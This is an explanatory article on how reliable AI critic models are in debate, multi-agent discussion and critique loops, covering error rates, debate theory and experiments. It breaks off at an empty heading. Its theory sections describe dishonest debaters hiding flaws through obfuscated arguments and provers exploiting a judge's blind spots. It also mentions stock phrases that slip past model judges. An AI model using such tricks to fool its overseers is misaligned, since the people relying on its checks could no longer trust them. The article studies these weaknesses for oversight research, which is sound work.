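# Soundness of critic models in AI debate and multi-agent critique systems

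## What a critic is and what it means for a critic to be sound

In research on language models, a critic is a model that examines another model's output and either accepts it or objects to it, usually with reasons. Developers use critics to help people grade answers that are hard to grade, to produce rewards during training, to send drafts back for revision and to discard bad answers before anyone acts on them. These uses all depend on the critic being reliable. Researchers call a reliable critic "sound", a term from logic and computer science with more than one meaning.

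### The roles, in a program with a bug

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's function used startswith() to check whether the path began with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a directory called "/safedir_old". CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to review code, commented that the check was insecure, named two ways around it (directories with similar names, and symbolic links, which are files that point elsewhere on the disk) and recommended another library function.

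The model that wrote the function is the proposer, and CriticGPT is the critic. The judge is the human reviewer or other language model that reads the function and the comment and decides whether to keep the function. A verifier is a checking procedure outside the language models, such as a test suite that calls the function with "/safedir_old/keys.txt" and records whether the file opens. Many papers also use "verifier" for a language model that grades answers, but such a model verifier is a critic and makes the same kinds of mistakes as other critics.

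Verifiers also have limits. A test suite that doesn't cover the awkward path would pass the faulty function, and for much work nobody can write tests. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which describes a benchmark of unsolved conjectures, the great majority of open mathematical problems call for a proof of a general statement, which leaves no object for a program to check. Even where a program can check the answer, the program may be wrong. In July 2026, two problems were removed from earlier benchmarks of this type because their verifiers did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

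A critic can gain some of a verifier's strength by attaching a witness to its objection, meaning evidence that a weaker party can check. The path "/safedir_old/keys.txt" is a witness because a judge who knows little about file systems can run the function on it and see the result.

### Who reads the critique

Critic systems differ in who reads the critique and what happens next. In judged debate, the proposer argues that its function is safe, the critic points to a code path that challenges that claim, and the judge reads both arguments and gives a verdict. The usual baseline in these experiments is consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer without an opponent.

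In multi-agent discussion, several models each write the function, read one another's versions and revise their own. After a few rounds, a vote or consensus decides the answer, rather than a judge. Papers often call this "multi-agent debate", which makes it easy to confuse with debate before a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explicitly distinguishes the two.

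In critique-passing, the critic's comment goes back to the proposer, which writes a new version. The loop stops when the critic accepts the answer or after a set number of rounds. The critic has more power here than in a debate, because there is no judge who could reject its objection before the proposer acts on it. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a case where a reviewing model rejected a correct answer to a geometry problem. The reviewer cited a real theorem about the nine-point circle to argue that there had to be fewer circles, and the proposer changed its correct answer of 17 to 7.

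Judged debate goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In this zero-sum game, two agents each answer a question and then take turns making statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question for each setting. They also proved that, with idealised players, such a game can settle far harder questions than its judge could settle alone. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to critique summaries, on the reasoning that it is easier to check a reported bug than to find one. They trained the same models to revise a summary in response to a critique, which is critique-passing in a single step. Multi-agent discussion took its standard form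 from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). In one of its transcripts, two copies of a model count the gems in a treasure chest and reach 225 and 595. The copy with 225 reads the other's working, recalculates and gets 560, then a round later adopts 595, the correct answer. Du and colleagues also found the models rather "agreeable", so convergence by itself is weak evidence that any of them found an error.

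### Three meanings of "sound"

The strictest meaning of soundness comes from interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory. A prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a computationally limited verifier and tries to convince it that a statement is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff set two conditions, which *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) restates. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement with high probability. Soundness means that, whatever the prover does, the verifier rejects a false statement with probability at least 1 − n^(−c), for every c > 0 and every sufficiently large statement length n.

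Soundness requires a bound that holds against the best possible deceiver, whereas a benchmark gives an average over the wrong answers it contains. The two can differ greatly for a language model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable reward checks in training, reports that a single symbol or stock opening phrase gets past some model judges most of the time. *Trust but Verify* (2026) builds a system of language models patterned on an interactive proof but claims neither completeness nor soundness for it, since a model verifier near the limit of its competence may reject good arguments as well as accept flawed ones.

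In automated planning, which looks for sequences of actions that lead from a starting state to a goal, a checker is sound if every plan it passes is correct. The standard example is VAL, a program that tests a plan against a formal description of the available actions and the goal. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose loops in which a language model suggests plans and programs like VAL check them. Any plan that passes is guaranteed to be correct, but the loop produces a plan only if the language model suggests a correct one. Kambhampati and colleagues call the checking programs "critics", although the guarantee holds because the check does not rely on a language model's judgement.

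*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) compares a validator program with a language model at finding structural defects in diagrams of arguments. The model found nearly all the planted defects, but it also objected to 11 of 112 correct diagrams and changed its verdict between three identical calls on 6.2% of the correct ones. The validator is sound because of how its check works, whereas the model's reliability is an observed frequency that must be measured again whenever the diagrams change.

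In work on critiques, soundness (or "validity") is a property of the individual critique, which is sound if the flaw it reports is real. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) formally defines a critique as a claim together with a witness, and calls it valid if a fixed verifier with a fixed effort budget upholds the claim after examining the witness. A critic that produces only valid critiques can still miss most errors. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using language models to check proofs in economic theory, notes that a checker's failure to refute a claim shows only that the attempts it made did not succeed.

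### Two error rates

The three meanings of soundness concern two kinds of mistake. A critic makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong output, and a false objection when it reports a flaw that isn't there. Soundness in interactive proofs and in planning limits false acceptances, while soundness of critiques limits false objections. A critic can trivially avoid false acceptances by objecting to everything, or false objections by accepting everything. Both error rates must be low for its acceptances and objections to deserve trust.

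A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a critic mostly accepts bad work or rejects good work. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) asked GPT-4 to check 100 of its own plans. It judged 61 correctly, but it passed 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected only 1 of the 55 valid ones. Newer models can err just as heavily in the other direction. In *FinVerBench* (2026), nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 95–100% of clean financial statements as inconsistent under one checklist prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes under the same prompt.

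The term "false positive" has opposite meanings in different papers. For Valmeekam and colleagues, a positive is an acceptance, so a false positive is a wrong plan that was accepted. Elasky and colleagues use the term the same way, as do Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes an agent for open mathematical problems. In *FinVerBench*, *Theorist Toolbox*, and *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for programs that detect invented citations, a positive is an alarm, so a false positive is a correct item that the checker flagged. A "low false positive rate" therefore means few bad acceptances in some papers and few spurious complaints in others.

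Error rates also need a clear denominator. A false acceptance rate is usually the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) instead divides by all answers, reporting a model verifier's 168 false acceptances and 81 false objections on 500 mathematics answers as 33.6% and 16.2%. *Checking the Checkers* repeats these percentages without specifying that they are shares of all 500 answers. If half of the 500 had been wrong, the usual false acceptance rate would have been 168 of 250, or 67%.

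### A right verdict and a right reason

Counting errors in this way treats the critic's output as a yes or a no. Most critiques also give reasons, and a correct verdict can come with a wrong or incomplete reason. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) uses a rating scale on which a critique that correctly calls an answer wrong scores higher if it also names the most important errors. McAleese and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a critique correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim. Its verdict on the program is right, but someone who acts on every line of it will make a needless change. They had reviewers score separately whether a critique caught the known bug and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks.

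CriticGPT's comment on the startswith() check shows a milder gap. The objection is valid, but the recommended function, os.path.commonpath(), compares the text of paths and does not follow symbolic links. Unless the program resolves the links first, the repair closes only one of the two holes named in the comment. This doesn't matter in a system that only discards rejected answers, but in critique-passing the proposer acts on the critic's reason, so the flaw carries over into the repair.

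What counts as a false objection also depends on this distinction. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a critic examined the reasoning behind 195 geometry solutions whose final answers were correct and refuted 181 of them. That is a false objection rate of 93% if every solution with a correct answer counts as right, even when its reasoning is faulty. But most of the objections to the reasoning may well be real. Human reviewers agreed with the critic on all 20 verdicts they checked, eight of which were refutations, and the critic's common complaints were about invented relations and theorems applied where their conditions did not hold. The rate of false objections to the reasoning is still unknown, because the check was small and about 12% of all 181 refutations depended on facts about the figure that the text did not fully settle.

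The standard can be just as unsettled outside mathematics. Kim and colleagues found that the ranking of citation checkers depends on how a hallucinated citation is defined, particularly on whether citing a real paper with the wrong venue counts.

### The same critic on different work

Suppose the standard is fixed and a critic objects to 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, so its false acceptance rate and false objection rate are both 10%. How far its verdicts can be trusted still depends on what share of the answers it sees are wrong. The counts per 1,000 answers are as follows.

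| Share of answers that are wrong | Real objections | Share of objections that are real | Wrong answers among those accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 of 140 | 32% | 5 of 860 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 90% | 50 of 500 | 10% |
| 95% | 855 of 860 | 99% | 95 of 140 | 68% |

If w is the share of answers that are wrong, α the false acceptance rate and β the false objection rate, then the share of objections that are real is w(1 − α) / [w(1 − α) + (1 − w)β], and the share of accepted answers that are wrong is wα / [wα + (1 − w)(1 − β)]. When almost all answers are right, false objections outnumber real ones even if β is only a few percent. When almost all answers are wrong, most of the accepted answers are wrong too.

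Mature code and published reference lists resemble the 5% row. On the *HALLMARK* test data, where a little over half the citations are faulty, GPT-5.1 flags 84% of the faulty citations and 41% of the valid ones, so about 71% of its flags are correct. If only 2% of citations were faulty and these rates stayed the same, 4% of its flags would be correct, and an editor would have to check about 25 flags to find one faulty citation.

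Open research problems resemble the 95% row, or a more extreme case. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that used AI to screen 700 conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős that a database listed as open. Human experts classed 13 as addressed, five by apparently new solutions and eight by solutions already in the literature. That ratio gives an idea of how rare a right answer can be, but the review warns that it is not a success rate, because it combines solving problems with finding existing solutions and assumes the database's labels are correct.

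Lu and colleagues measure a critic's usefulness by its "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. This approximates the improvement from drawing new answers until the critic accepts one. In the 95% row the gain is 27 percentage points, from 5% to 32%. That helps a mathematician choose which proofs to read, but it doesn't justify relying on an accepted proof without reading it. For 90% of accepted answers to be right on this stream, with the false objection rate unchanged, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5%.

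In practice, soundness therefore depends on both the critic and the stream of work it judges. The table understates this dependence because it holds the two error rates fixed as the work changes, while measured rates vary with the work. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that a model that is good at solving problems is more prone to pass wrong answers when it or a model of its own family wrote them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that a model verifier for software repairs was more lenient on easy issues, and that estimating its error rates issue by issue cut the error in forecasts of the whole system's performance from 5.35 to 2.74 points. It also examined 19 reward models, which score answers and pass those above a threshold. At a fixed threshold, wrong answers from a stronger proposer passed more often than those from a weaker one. The difference disappeared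 once the threshold was reset for each proposer so that 90% of its correct answers passed, but this adjustment requires knowing which answers are correct.

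## Theory: what debate and the exchange of critiques can guarantee

A critic's error rates change with the work it reviews, so theorists have looked for rules of exchange under which the right answer wins even if nobody has measured those rates beforehand. They have found such rules for judged debate, but only under strong assumptions about the debaters and the judge. For multi-agent discussion, the best-known theorem shows that, under its assumptions, discussion does not change each agent's expected accuracy.

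### One false step is enough

In the oldest result, Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle every question in PSPACE with the help of two debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the question, even if this takes exponential time. Alone, the judge could settle the questions in P, which are quick to answer. With one adviser, it could also settle those in NP, where a "yes" comes with a proof that is quick to check.

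Debate goes further because the two sides alternate. Write q for the question and H for the judge's procedure. The proposer wins if it has an opening statement x0 such that, whatever the critic replies (x1), it has a further statement x2, and so on until H accepts the exchange. In logical notation, the proposer wins if

∃x0 ∀x1 ∃x2 … H(q, x0, x1, x2, …) = 1.

Every question in PSPACE has an equivalent of this form, so perfect play leads to the right answer.

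Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea by counting primes. Suppose the proposer claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). It must also give the count for each half of the range. To reach seven, it has to lie about at least one half. For instance, it might correctly claim four primes from 1 to 8 but falsely claim three from 9 to 16, where there are two. The critic picks the second half, and the proposer splits it again, claiming two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16. Two more splits lead to the claim that 9 is prime, which the judge can reject by dividing by 3. The judge only has to add a few numbers and test one. The same game for the primes up to 2^100 takes 100 rounds.

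The proposer's statements form a tree in which each claim follows from the claims below it. If the top claim is false, at least one of the claims directly below it is false, and so on down to a step simple enough for the judge to check. The critic only has to follow one such path of false claims. If the top claim is true and the proposer is honest, every branch is true and the critic loses whichever branch it challenges. A false objection therefore does no harm, because the judge checks the disputed step and upholds it. Debate has no similar protection against false acceptances, because a false claim stands if the critic takes the wrong branch or gives up.

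In human debating contests, a team loses marks for leaving an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues instead want the judge to rule against a debater as soon as one of its claims is refuted, however convincing its other claims were, and to treat a change of argument as an admission of defeat. They acknowledge that this rule is awkward for conclusions that rest on many pieces of weak evidence. They suggest that debaters attach a confidence level to each point, so that a weak point can lose only if the debater overstated it.

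### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting game, the critic has to know the true count for every interval. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers up to 2^n. For n = 200, that is about 10^30 steps, more than any computer can carry out. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit that.

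*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains this "obfuscated arguments problem" with an example from cryptography. Two debaters are given the product of two large random primes. Both know from a fast test that the number is composite, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The proposer claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. The proposer then divides whichever interval the critic picks into ten more.

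A critic in this position can only guess. If each claim splits into ten subclaims at each of six levels, the argument ends in a million elementary steps. If one of them is false and the critic picks its path at random, it has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the flaw. Otherwise, the judge examines a true step and rules for the proposer.

The judge can't fix this by siding with a critic who says there must be an error somewhere, since a dishonest critic can say the same about any long, correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that obfuscation also arose on its own in earlier debate experiments, and they suspect that debaters will tend towards it in some settings.

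### Writing out the whole argument

One remedy is to make the proposer write down every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers one question at a time. The proposer carries out a task of T steps, some of which consult the oracle, and publishes the full record. The critic names a step it believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs only about T log T work, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task. Obfuscation fails because the critic can find any flaw by going through the record.

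People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second version of the protocol works with probabilities. In one example, the proposer reviews the literature on caffeine and learning, excludes a study, and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would see a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, human raters assess the study, and the proposer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

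The number of judgements in this version grows with K², where K measures how far small shifts in human answers can move the final result. If K stays constant as tasks get longer, so does the number of judgements, though it can still be large. The published protocol has the judge draw 192d² log 100 samples, where d = 150K, which is about 20 million for K = 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used different constants in a machine-checked version of the proof, so the figure probably reflects the proof method more than any practical need.

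The proposer has the larger burden. For a software change, it would have to document why every part of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The theorem also doesn't cover conclusions a model reaches in a way people couldn't check even with a full written record.

The 2023 protocol has two debaters compete because the main theorems about interactive proofs with a single prover fail once a computation can consult a black-box oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops doubly-efficient single-prover protocols for such computations. Where these protocols apply, the judge does not need a critic.

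### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) proposes a way to keep the branching arguments of the original game without asking the critic to find the flaw. The critic, called the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. The proposer, called the prover, then picks a subclaim whose estimate it disputes. The 2026 version of the protocol runs as follows.

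1. The prover declares the main claim true or false, and the estimator gives a probability that it is true. The prover earns a small reward if its declaration matches a random draw from that probability.
2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It also breaks the claim into subclaims, with a rule that turns answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim.
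3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over the answers to the subclaims. It can thus express the belief that one of them is false without identifying it.
4. The protocol draws a set of answers from this distribution, combines them by the rule and compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability. The prover gains if it named the direction of the discrepancy correctly and loses if it named the wrong one. The estimator's gain or loss is the reverse.
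5. The prover chooses a subclaim to pursue. The estimator's probability for that subclaim becomes the new target, and the process repeats from step 2. At the lowest level, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

In the earlier example, a false claim depends on ten subclaims, one of which is false, though neither player knows which. The estimator gives the whole claim a probability of 0. It then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the one, so every subclaim has a probability of 0.9. Every random draw from this joint distribution contains one false subclaim, which matches the initial 0, so the prover gains nothing from the draw. When the prover picks a subclaim, it picks a true one nine times in ten, as the estimator predicted, so it gains nothing on average by calling the estimate too high or too low. The estimator needs the joint distribution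 because ten independent probabilities of 0.9 would imply a 35% chance that the whole claim is true, and the prover could exploit the conflict with the initial 0.

If the prover knew which subclaim was false, an estimator with access to the prover's strategy could use that knowledge too. The proof generalizes this idea. It starts with an estimator that assigns every combination of answers equal probability. Whenever some test based on the prover's strategy can distinguish the estimates from the truth, the proof uses that test to correct them. The number of possible corrections is limited, so the process ends with estimates that the prover can't beat by more than a small margin.

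The resulting theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of levels in the argument and ρ a measure of its fragility.

- **Completeness:** an honest prover that can answer every subclaim correctly, and whose argument is stable, can secure an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, however powerful.
- **Soundness:** for any prover that answers a share P of the questions correctly, there is an estimator of comparable computing power that limits the prover's average reward to P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator grows.

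A prover that is right on half of the questions can therefore get little more than half the reward that an honest prover can secure. This guarantee limits only the average reward over many questions, so the judge may still favour the wrong side on some of them. Soundness in an interactive proof is stronger because it limits the chance of error on each false statement.

### Why the argument has to be stable

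An argument is ρ-stable if small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, no matter how the errors depend on each other.

Suppose a true claim has ten true subclaims. If all ten must hold, a single error overturns the conclusion, and ρ is 10. If any six are enough, at least five must fail together to overturn it, and ρ is 2. The difference matters when an estimator wrongly rates the main claim as certainly false, because it must then assign some probability of error to the subclaims. If all ten must hold, that probability can be as low as a tenth for each subclaim, a hundredth for each of the ten subclaims below it, and so on. If six are enough, at least one subclaim must have a probability of error of at least a half. The table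 compares the two cases for an argument with six levels.

| | All ten subclaims must hold | Any six of the ten are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Fragility ρ | 10 | 2 |
| Doubt that remains for the human judgement to expose | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 64 |
| Reward that an honest prover can secure | 1/10,000,000 | 1/128 |

Arguments tend to be stable when their conclusions rest on overlapping evidence, such as the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. Most mathematical proofs are not stable, because one false lemma can bring down the theorem. A prover that has only unstable arguments will lose even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these false objections in exchange for protection against false acceptances, since the soundness result holds whether or not the argument is stable. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a proof assistant and use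 the protocol for subclaims that are less precise.

An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's current authors found the error and corrected it by using the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

The other restriction is on q, the number of subclaims at each step. The bound on the estimator's size contains a factor of 2^(3q), because the estimator has to represent a probability for every combination of answers. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for the ten in the example above. An argument can be rewritten with fewer subclaims per step, but that adds levels, and the honest prover's reward falls with each level.

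### An attempt with real models

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first complete attempt to run prover-estimator debate with trained language models. The prover and estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. They debated the correctness of proposed answers to questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human at the last step, using a majority vote over repeated checks.

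Training ran for up to 100 iterations. In each iteration, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator so that its probabilities better matched the larger models' judgments of whether the subclaims were true. Every fifth iteration, they also trained the prover on its rewards by reinforcement learning. The debates did not become reliably truthful. Some training led to strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, and some led to uninformative exchanges.

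Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives at equilibrium and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that the small scale of the models is not the whole explanation. The outcome is a reminder that an equilibrium with good properties can be hard to reach, but the experiment is too far from the theorem to settle the matter. An untrained estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability. During training, the estimator minimised its squared error instead of playing the zero-sum game the theorem describes. The setup also allowed independent probabilities for the subclaims, which aren't enough to defend against the obfuscated argument in the example above.

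### What the theorems take for granted

All these results assume near-optimal players. In the 2018 game, the critic must find a false branch whenever there is one. In doubly-efficient debate, both sides must predict human judgements accurately at every step. For prover-estimator debate, the proof shows that a good estimator exists, but nobody can build one by following the proof, because each correction requires a comparison with the truth. Training has to produce one in some other way.

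Debaters that learn to play well may not continue to do so. Irving and colleagues described a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they never encounter any, and are then beaten by a debater that starts lying again. They noted that using a pool of opponents from earlier stages of training sometimes prevents such cycles, but isn't guaranteed to.

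Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the prover will mostly be right at equilibrium if it chooses its strategy before the estimator responds. To guarantee more than 95% correct answers with the stable six-level argument above, the prover must have a suitable argument for all but about 8 in every 100,000 questions. This requirement is strict because the honest prover's reward is small, and a few questions without a suitable argument can outweigh it.

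The theorems also define the correct answer in terms of the judge. In the protocols with an oracle, it is the answer a person would reach after checking every step. The 2023 protocol allows a person's answers to vary, as long as the probability of each answer is fixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate still works if the judge is consistently wrong about some questions.

Such errors are dangerous in a debate even when they are rare, because the debaters choose what the judge sees. A judge who is wrong about 1% of elementary steps would do well on randomly chosen steps, but a proposer that knows the judge's blind spots can build its argument around them. One possible blind spot is belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, which Irving and colleagues listed among their main worries. They proposed remedies such as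 majority votes among judges, better instructions and training, and left it to experiments to show whether people judge well enough.

Finally, the players must receive rewards often enough to learn from them. If a guessing critic exposes an obfuscated flaw once in a million debates, training will almost never punish the proposer for lying. Prover-estimator debate needs fewer debates, on the order of ρ^d, to produce a useful signal. For the six-level arguments in the table, that is about 64 debates if any six of the ten subclaims are enough, but still a million if all ten must hold.

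### Discussion without a judge

In multi-agent discussion, no agent earns a reward for exposing a false step. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models how an agent's belief changes as it reads the other agents' answers.

In this model, an agent holds a positive weight for each possible answer. To respond, it draws probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those weights, then draws an answer using those probabilities. Its overall chance of giving a particular answer is that answer's weight divided by the sum of the weights. After each round, the agent counts how often each answer appears among those it has read, including its own, and adds each count to that answer's weight.

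Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It reads five answers, each right with probability 0.6 independently of the others. If c of them are right, its new belief is (3 + c)/10.

| Right answers among the five | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 |
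| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.6, so reading the five answers gains nothing on average. A majority of the answers is right in the last three rows, which together have a probability of 68%, so voting gains eight percentage points over a single agent.

Discussion before the vote even lowers accuracy slightly in this example, from 68.3% for a vote on the agents' first answers to 66.7% for a vote on their next ones. If all five agents start with the same weights and read the same five answers, they shift in the same direction, and their errors are no longer independent.

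A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is one, provided that it equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. The reason is visible in the formula for the update. An agent with total weight S and belief p that reads m answers moves, on average, to

(S·p + m·p̄) / (S + m),

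where p̄ is the average belief of the agents it reads. If p̄ equals p, the result is p.

The same paper proves that if the right answer is the most likely single answer, the chance that a vote selects it approaches 1 as the number of independent agents grows. With 101 agents like the one above, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But if each agent had only a 0.4 chance of being right and the rest of the probability fell on one wrong answer, a majority of five would be right 32% of the time, and a larger group would do worse. Copies of one model also tend to share mistakes, so voting helps less in practice than these calculations suggest.

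Choi and colleagues tested five copies each of two small 2024 models on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72% for a single agent, 77% for voting without discussion and at most 74% for any form of discussion followed by voting. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 72% and at most 70%. The average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts.

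One result fits the model less well. On arithmetic problems, a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time and a vote without discussion was right 99% of the time, but after five rounds in which every agent read all the others' answers, the vote was right only 67% of the time. Updates that are neutral on average do not easily explain this drop, and wrong answers seem to have been more persuasive than right ones on these problems.

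### When talking helps

Discussion can also favor correct answers. In the basic model, a right answer has the same influence as a wrong one, but real agents also exchange reasons, and a correct derivation may persuade where a faulty one doesn't. In the treasure-chest example from Du and colleagues, one copy corrected its count after reading the other's working.

One way to represent this is to weight each answer by how confident the agent giving it sounds. This helps only if more confident answers are more likely to be right. Suppose the agents that give right answers sound more certain, so the agent in the example counts each right answer twice. Its expected belief then rises from 0.6 to 0.68 in one round. If the agents that give wrong answers sound more certain, and the agent counts those answers twice instead, its expected belief falls to 0.51.

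A second reply is that the agents should differ. Choi and colleagues cite a line of work that builds groups from different language models or gives the agents different personas. In such groups the condition of the martingale theorem fails for individual agents, since a weak agent can expect to improve by reading stronger ones, and the stronger agents can expect to get worse. Suppose three agents have beliefs of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 in the right answer and a total weight of 5 each. After they all read one another for one round, their expected beliefs are about 0.79, 0.54 and 0.48, and the average is still 0.6. Choi and colleagues extend their theorem to diverse groups by showing that a measure of the group's collective belief is a martingale. The simple average can still rise. In this example it rises to 0.63 if the strongest agent has a total weight of 50, because the agent with the most accurate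 belief is then also the one that changes its belief least readily.

The evidence on personas is mixed. Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B roles such as doctor, psychologist and mathematician. On professional medicine questions, discussion reached 84% accuracy and voting alone reached 82%. On school mathematics problems, with a different set of roles, voting reached 94% and the best form of discussion 89%. Discussion among identical agents also beat voting on some benchmarks, including medicine and common-sense questions, usually by two or three points. These gains are small, but they are a fair reason not to conclude from the theorem that discussion never helps.

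The strongest case for discussion is that agents can check one another's proposals. A simple calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose two agents answer independently, each with probability p of being right. One of them then examines the other's answer and adopts it if it finds no fault. As before, let α be its false acceptance rate and β its false objection rate. It gains when its own answer was wrong and it accepts a right one, and it loses when its own answer was right and it accepts a wrong one. The expected change in its accuracy is

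p(1 − p)(1 − β) − p(1 − p)α = p(1 − p)(1 − α − β).

The change is positive if α + β is less than 1, that is, if the agent accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts both equally often, the change is zero, as in the martingale theorem. With p = 0.6 and both error rates at 10%, accuracy rises by 19 points. With the error rates Valmeekam and colleagues measured for GPT-4 as a critic of its own plans, it would rise by only 3 points. The calculation also assumes that an agent's errors as a critic are unrelated to its errors as a proposer. An agent that has made a mistake may well miss the same mistake in another's work, which would reduce the gain further.

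Choi and colleagues measured how much a truthful signal helps in debate. They fixed an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, which is possible only with access to the answer key. With Qwen2.5-7B and five rounds of discussion among all agents, this raised average accuracy from 71% to 83%, compared with 77% for voting alone. They then replaced the answer key with the majority opinion. Agents that kept their answer when it matched the majority reached 75%, and agents that adopted the majority answer 30% of the time reached 76%. Using the majority opinion recovered most of the accuracy lost through discussion but did not beat a simple vote, presumably because it contains no information that the vote lacks.

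Debate and discussion therefore both raise expected accuracy only if some participant's criticism tracks the truth. In a debate, the critic must be able to find a false step or give a fair estimate of how likely one is, and in a discussion, some agent must be more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which reports experiments with code and logic, recommends checking two things before using debate to label new kinds of data: whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge, and whether the judge responds to the critique by verifying the answer or simply takes the critic's word for it.

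## Tests on labelled errors: how often critics, alone and in panels, are right

The most direct way to test whether a critic's verdicts are correct is to give it work whose flaws are already known, then count how often it accepts flawed pieces and how often it objects to correct ones.

### Recognising a flaw and stating it

A critic may fail to report a flaw because it did not detect it, or because it detected that something was wrong but could not describe what. Saunders and colleagues proposed separating these failures by comparing three measures of answer quality. G is the average quality of a model's answers. D is the quality of the answer picked from N attempts by a discriminator, a model trained to predict whether people would find something to criticise. C is the quality of the answer chosen by critiquing each attempt and taking the one with the least severe flaw. If D is higher than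 C, the model detects flaws that its critiques fail to describe.

On simple tasks, C was higher than D. Saunders and colleagues attributed this to an unequal comparison, because people checked that each critique was valid before it counted, while nobody corrected the discriminator. They also defined a fairer comparison, in which a model that predicts how helpful people would find a critique does the checking instead. The difference matters for any critic that works without human review, because C credits a critic for its valid objections after people have discarded the false ones.

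In 2024, McAleese and colleagues returned to the question with code. They trained classifiers to tell whether somebody had tampered with a program, and looked at the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. If the classifier had captured all the knowledge in the model, critics should have done badly on these cases too, but they still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. McAleese and colleagues concluded that a classifier's score is a poor measure of a model's knowledge, and did not measure the gap.

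### Bugs that contractors planted

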